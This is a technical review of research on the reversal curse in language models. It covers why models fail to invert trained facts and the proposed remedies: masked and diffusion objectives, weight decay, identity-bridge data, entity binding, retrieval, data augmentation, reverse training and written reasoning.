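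Two distant vectors could still have a consistent relationship, as when the same shift takes "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman". To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted each fact's reverse vector from its forward vector. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell these differences from the differences between the vectors of two separate facts. For Gemma, the probe couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For BERT, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

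The evidence for this is only suggestive. A linear probe can detect a relationship only if a weighted sum of the vector's components reveals it, and the researchers acknowledge that the model might convert one direction into the other by a nonlinear operation. The distance measurements are averages over just 20 facts. The vectors also come from just before the model outputs two different names, so we would expect some distance between them even if the fact behind them were the same.

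After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than that the two names go together.

### Is the training objective to blame?

The masking results suggest that the training objective is the main cause. Results from masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order, seem to support this. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on parent-child pairs in one order. The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream correctly answered between 44% and 54% of reverse questions, while Llama-3.1-8B answered at most 16% and two Qwen models at most 3%.

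Jeon and colleagues argue, however, that the objective can't be the whole explanation. Masking A in "A is B" trains the model on "blank is B", but the reverse question has the form "B is blank", which the model never trains on. Something else must transfer the learning from one form to the other.

In their one-layer model, a token B at position $j$ adds $\alpha_{ij} Y_{AB}$ to the score of A at a blank in position $i$. The weight $Y_{AB}$ measures how strongly B supports A as the missing word, regardless of B's position. The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from the blank to B, which does depend on position. Training on "blank is B" raises $Y_{AB}$, and the model uses the same weight to fill in "B is blank". Next-token training on "A is B" raises $Y_{BA}$ instead and does not change $Y_{AB}$. This is the same asymmetry as in Zhu and colleagues' model.

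This account predicts that reverse accuracy should depend on how a model represents position, and it did in one-layer diffusion models trained on ten-token sequences. With the same objective and data, reverse accuracy was 43.1% with rotary encoding, the usual choice in current language models, 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into the content being copied, and 99.8% with one that only adds a distance penalty to attention. A one-layer next-token model scored 0%.

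Diffusion models also have trouble with questions that don't reverse anything. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on parent-child facts. The model scored 92.00% on "Who is A's parent?" but only 24.45% on "Whose child is A?", though both ask for the parent, as in training. On the reversed questions, it scored 46.73% for "Who is B's child?" and 24.92% for "Whose parent is B?" The paper presents these lower scores as the reversal curse, but much of the drop may come from the change of wording.

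### Which solution gradient descent prefers

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent favours some of them. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* attributes the reversal curse to this preference. As in Huang and colleagues' analysis of out-of-context reasoning, gradient descent favours a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm. The paper proposes adding training sentences that state no new fact, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

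A stripped-down example shows why this could work. Let the columns of a 2 × 2 matrix stand for the inputs A and B, and the rows for the outputs A and B. Training on "A is B" requires a 1 in the lower left, and the reverse fact would be an entry $t$ in the upper right. Adding "A is A" and "B is B" requires 1s on the diagonal as well:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & t \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

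For $t \geq 0$, the nuclear norm of the left-hand matrix is $1 + t$, which is smallest when $t = 0$, so the model doesn't learn the reverse. The right-hand matrix, which includes the identity sentences, has a norm of about 2.24 when $t = 0$ but only 2 when $t = 1$. Its minimum-norm solution therefore includes the reverse fact.

The paper proves a fuller version for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. The proof assumes that the embedding of "wife" is the negative of the embedding of "husband", so the inverse relation is built into the model before training.

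In Llama-3.2-1B, the added data raised reversal accuracy on husband-wife pairs from zero to about 50%. The version that worked said that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, alongside repeated statements that Alice's husband is Bob. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work at all. The successful sentence is a tautology, but replacing "Alice's husband" with "Bob" turns it into the reversed fact, so this isn't a strict test of reversal. The sentence may also help partly because it trains the model to predict Alice's name after the word "wife". The models sometimes learned a wrong shortcut and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

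In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for the role of optimization. They trained 12-layer next-token models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who was whose father or mother, so the models had to infer this from facts about sons and daughters. Every model failed when trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With more weight decay, some models reached near-perfect accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting point still failed.

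In a successful model, a separate matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$ described the link between two people's internal vectors, again through a score of the form $s^\top M_r\, o$. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a good matrix for "wife". Zhu and colleagues' model lacks this connection between directions. The task was easier than the celebrity test because relatives shared a family name, which narrowed the choice to a few people, and other facts about the family gave further clues.

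### Binding names to concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how models connect names to the things they name. When they gave every entity a single symbol with its own learned embedding, ordinary transformers learned to reverse unseen facts. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When they gave the entities two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%.

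They suggest two reasons, inconsistency and entanglement. Inconsistency arises because a model recognises a name in its early layers but produces one in its late layers, so it may never learn that Barrington as input and Barrington as output are the same person. Entanglement occurs when people with similar names activate some of the same units. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the activations for two people, a training step meant for one also moves the representation of the other in proportion to $\alpha \cdot \beta$.

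To reduce inconsistency, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. It could reverse facts, but it did worse as it was given more layers or as more people shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that keeps similar names apart helped considerably. The design can't yet be used on ordinary language because it needs to be told where the entities are in the text and requires each name to belong to only one entity.

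The success with single symbols seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' results, since their entities were also single tokens, but the training data may explain the difference. Wang and Sun used thousands of entities and six pairs of inverse relations, and a test entity would usually be the input in some facts and the answer in others. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a test entity had only one of these roles.

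### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations overlap, and existing experiments already rule out the simplest form of each. Models trained on the next-token objective can learn reversal, as Kim and colleagues' models and Wang and Sun's single-symbol models did. Masking doesn't guarantee reversal, as the position-encoding results show. Single-token names aren't enough either, since Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model failed with them, but they may still matter. With the identity-bridge data, Llama reached nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, but only 10% with three-token names.

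A better test would vary the objective, the weight decay and the length of names separately, with the same strict reversals throughout. If binding is the main obstacle, single-token names should help under next-token training even when weight decay stays the same. If the identity bridge works because training prefers a small nuclear norm, it should stop working in a one-layer model that trains $W_O W_V^\top$ as a single matrix, where gradient descent favours a different norm. In the 2 × 2 example, that norm is smallest at $t = 0$ with or without the identity sentences.

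Whether a model stores a fact and its reverse as one entry or two is a separate question, and editing the fact would test it more directly than a linear probe. When Kim and colleagues edited a fact in a model with the bilinear structure, the reverse changed too, but it didn't in models without that structure. Researchers could run the same test on Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked models without knowing how they encode the fact. If those models store two entries, editing "A is B" should not change their answer to the reverse question.

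## Giving trained facts back to the model: retrieval, added inferences and reasoning

If a model can reverse facts in its prompt but not facts in its weights, putting a trained fact back into the prompt should cure the failure. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested this prediction. Suppose the training data include the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". There are two questions to ask about it, each with or without the sentence in the prompt, and the researchers predicted these results:

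| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Wrong |

The three correct answers show that the model has learned the fact and can reverse it when the sentence is in the prompt, but not when the sentence is missing.

The term "latent learning" comes from experiments on rats in the 1920s. Rats that explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water there. When they returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water, so they had learned where it was before they needed it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that gradient descent mostly fails to produce this kind of learning. Gradient descent stores what helps the model predict the training text, which may not include the answer to a different question about that text.

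### Retrieving the original document

For their simplest experiment, the researchers trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. There were 20 relations, each with an inverse (for example, "contains" and "subset of"), which gave 20,000 facts. The training data stated all of them in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse too, leaving 200 reversals for the test. One in eight training documents stated a fact in both directions, but none did so for the 200 test facts.

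An ordinary transformer recalled the test facts in the forward direction but scored close to zero on their reversals, even though it had seen 99% of the facts both ways. Wang and Sun got better results with single-symbol entities, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Weight decay is one possible explanation, since it determined whether some of Kim and colleagues' models succeeded.

A second model had what the researchers call oracle retrieval. Whenever it processed a fact, its context also contained a training document with the relevant information, mixed with some unrelated documents. "Oracle" means the right document is always included, which no real search system can guarantee. The model received these documents in both training and testing, but it wasn't trained to predict their text. It did very well on the 200 reversals. The benefit disappeared when the researchers supplied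 only unrelated documents, so extra context alone doesn't explain it.

This success is not surprising, because retrieval turns the table's one difficult case into an easy one. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that the result partly restates why retrieval-augmented generation, the common practice of adding search results to a prompt, is useful. In a more informative test, they removed the training documents that stated a fact in both directions. Accuracy on the reversals was then only about 12%, even though the oracle still supplied the right document.

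Having the right sentence in context is therefore not enough, because the model must also have learned how to use it. Training on documents that state a fact both ways can teach this. The first statement makes the second easier to predict, so gradient descent strengthens the attention heads that attend to the first. Ordinary web text presumably contains many such documents, which would explain why pretrained models can reverse facts in a prompt. In a second task, models had to encode messages using codebooks from their training data. When no training document showed a codebook and its use together, accuracy with retrieval was again low, around 6%.

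Lampinen and colleagues compare retrieval to episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which in mammals depends on the hippocampus, a brain region. A long-standing theory holds that the hippocampus learns quickly so that the neocortex can learn slowly, without new experiences overwriting old knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that episodic memory also helps because recalling a whole experience makes all of it available again, including details that had no use when it happened. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some animal experiments but not in others.

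They also trained artificial agents to find objects in mazes, then sent them to objects they had passed but never had to reach. Retrieving earlier episodes helped, but performance was still far from perfect. In one version, the retrieved episodes had to start at or near the agent's current position, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on retrieving the right memory. Finding the right text is easy for "Who taught Aristotle?", since a simple text search for "Aristotle" finds the sentence about Plato regardless of word order. It is harder when the question and the relevant document have no words in common.

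### Adding inferences to the training data

Developers can also use a model's ability to reverse facts in context before training, by adding the inferences it generates to the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* tested this with two prompts. In one, the researchers gave a language model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and inferences, with examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the other, they gave it the entire training dataset and asked for everything that followed from one document. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original data and the generated text.

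Augmented fine-tuning raised reversal accuracy on the celebrity facts from near zero to about the level of in-context learning. On the category hierarchy, it often did better than in-context learning. The main exception was a test in which the training data stated only which larger category something belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest.

The generated sentences only reorder information that the data already implied. "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" puts her name after the title, so next-token prediction trains the model to produce the name from the title. The masked training that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested also required the model to predict in this direction. High accuracy after augmentation is therefore not evidence that a model can reverse what is in its weights, because the reversal happened in a prompt before training and the weights store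 the result.

The placement of the added sentences also matters. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, augmentation worked better when the researchers split documents into separate sentences. *New News* (2025), which fine-tuned models on invented news stories, reports a related problem called contextual shadowing. Models learned a story less well when the training text contained the story followed by paraphrases or questions about it. A likely reason is that the model can predict the later text by looking back at the story, which leaves less for gradient descent to store in the weights. If so, training a model on documents that teach it to use its context is a poor way to teach it the facts in them. In *New News*, models learned much more when they trained on questions and answers they had written themselves.

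The main weakness of augmentation is that someone has to anticipate the questions. The prompt for single sentences used examples to elicit reversals, and the celebrity test consists of reversals. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), which tested an earlier method of adding model-written implications, reused a prompt from another of its experiments. Accuracy on reversals improved substantially, but the problem remained "far from solved", possibly in part because the prompt was less specific.

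Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether augmentation teaches a model to reverse facts in general. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate hierarchies of invented categories and augmented the training data with inferences about only one. Augmentation improved strict reversals in that hierarchy, probably because the generated text included the test questions. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning in the other hierarchy, so the model had not learned to reverse facts in general.

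### Training on text written backwards

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative that requires no inference. The model is trained on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed. If names and titles are kept intact, the Barrington sentence becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington".

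The backwards text still states that Barrington directed the film, but in what amounts to a second language with English words. Reverse training therefore works only if what the model learns from backwards text carries over to ordinary questions. An added inference, by contrast, restates the fact in normal English, such as by changing "directed" to "was directed by".

It carries over if the reversal keeps the answer intact. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on facts about fictitious celebrities, then asked it for each fact in the untrained direction.

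| Fine-tuning data | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Plus reversed text, names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Plus reversed text, random segments intact | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact doesn't help with descriptions, because the model still learns to write them backwards. Random segments of up to 25 tokens are often long enough to contain a whole description, so its words can stay in order. The effect of reversing words within a phrase is clearer in an experiment with artificial names. When the researchers reversed the order of all the words, accuracy was 95.8% for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names. When they kept names intact, it was 100% for both.

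The procedure is automatic, so it can be applied to pretraining data without anyone choosing which facts to restate. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in both directions. The model could name a celebrity from a parent's name within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. Both scores are low, partly because the models were small.

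Reverse training also helps with some questions more than others. On the synthetic biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, it raised accuracy from zero to 99.0% when the model had to name a person given all six attributes, but accuracy stayed at zero when the model was given only a birth date. A reversed biography puts the name after all the attributes, and Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model therefore links the name to the whole combination.

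### Recalling facts in written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can put facts into its own context. If it writes down that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", it can then reverse that sentence as if a user had supplied it. But it learned the fact starting from her name, which is the answer it has to find when asked who directed the film.

Chaudhry and colleagues studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 120 fictional celebrities, 60 of whom appeared in training only with the name first. To offset the fine-tuned model's preference for names it has learned to output, they included 120 training examples in which the prompt was a request for a random name from the dataset and contained no description. Fine-tuning alone still failed on the reversed questions, and allowing up to 16 attempts per question made no difference.

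This control is useful but probably incomplete. A model that picked evenly among the 120 names would be right at least once in 16 attempts with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{119}{120}\right)^{16} \approx 0.125.$$

A model that gains nothing from 16 attempts isn't choosing among the names with equal probability, and it may still be more likely to output the 60 names it learned to produce after descriptions. The result shows that learning to output a name isn't enough for reversal, but it doesn't show that every name was equally available as an answer.

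To teach the model to reason about what it had learned, the researchers first had another Gemini model write a few examples of such reasoning. They instructed it to recall only facts *about* whatever it was currently considering and, if that failed, to guess candidates and check them. They fine-tuned their model on these examples and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Of the 60 name-first celebrities, 30 were available for this training, and the researchers tested the model on the other 30.

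One successful answer shows the method at work. The question asks who is the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model proceeds as follows:

1. It names a celebrity from the dataset, Cassidy Hammond, without any apparent connection to diving.
2. It recalls Hammond's description, the architect of a floating city. This is the direction it learned in training.
3. It compares that description with the one in the question, finds that they don't match, and moves on to another name.
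4. After rejecting 22 people, some of them more than once, it reaches Dominic Mullins and recalls that he swam with the Kraken.
5. It checks several more people, including another record-breaking free-diver, and then answers "Dominic Mullins".

This is search rather than inversion. The model gets from Mullins to the Kraken and compares two descriptions that are both in its context, so it never needs to get from the Kraken to Mullins. Someone with a phone number could find its owner the same way, by reading through an alphabetical phone book entry by entry.

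Accuracy on a single attempt was nevertheless low. More attempts helped, but the model remained well below its performance with the whole dataset in the prompt. The search can fail because the right name never comes up or because the model misremembers a description. Let $q$ be the probability that the right name comes up, $v$ the probability that the model then recognises it, and $f$ the probability that it accepts any given wrong candidate. If it checks $m$ wrong candidates first, and the checks are independent, its chance of success is

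$$q\,v\,(1-f)^m.$$

Even if $q$ and $v$ were both 1, a 2% error rate on each of 22 wrong candidates would reduce the chance of success to about 64%. When the dataset is in the prompt, attention can match the question's description directly to the right sentence, so the model doesn't need to list candidates from memory.

The Mullins answer contains errors of this kind. It credits the mystery series "Celestial Detective" to two different authors and the discovery of the ancient city of Zanaris to two different archaeologists, and it corrects neither error. It does correct some other mistakes, but those may be a learned habit, because the instructions for the examples were to make deliberate mistakes and then correct them.

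Reinforcement learning may also have strengthened the model's memory of the test celebrities, since the model may have mentioned them as candidates and received a reward when its final answer was right. Chaudhry and colleagues prevented this leak in the category experiments but not here. They consider it unimportant because single-attempt accuracy was close to that on strict reversals in the second category hierarchy, where they did prevent it.

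### Why multi-step inferences gain more

On the category hierarchies, reasoning helped much more with syllogisms than with strict reversals. In the first hierarchy, accuracy on syllogisms was close to that of in-context learning. To work out that dogs are warm-blooded, a model can start from "dogs", recall that they are mammals, write this down, and then recall that mammals are warm-blooded. Each step starts from something in its context and follows a fact in the trained direction. In a strict reversal, no chain of trained facts leads from the question to the answer, so the model has to guess where to start. Non-strict reversals also improved, since the model can reach the answer through other facts.

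These gains carried over to the second hierarchy, where augmentation had failed. The comparison models were also trained with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning, so the extra training alone can't explain the difference.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a natural example in 2023. GPT-4 could give the Bible verse before a quoted one by writing the quoted verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online have verse numbers both before and after the verses, so every step follows an order that occurs in the training data. They suggested adding line numbers to other important documents so that models could use the same method.

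Reasoning also helps with real facts. On Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, it raised GPT-5's accuracy by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones. The gain on direct questions means that reasoning does more than compensate for word order. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how it helps with simple factual questions, again using Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Much of the rest came from recalling related facts, which made the answer easier to retrieve.

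Real questions also contain clues that narrow the search. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed can start with Scottish bands of the period, but a question about a Kraken has no clue that would narrow down a list of invented names. The model still has to rely on its own memory for each fact it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues checked these intermediate facts against web searches and found that reasoning with false ones was substantially more likely to end in a false answer.
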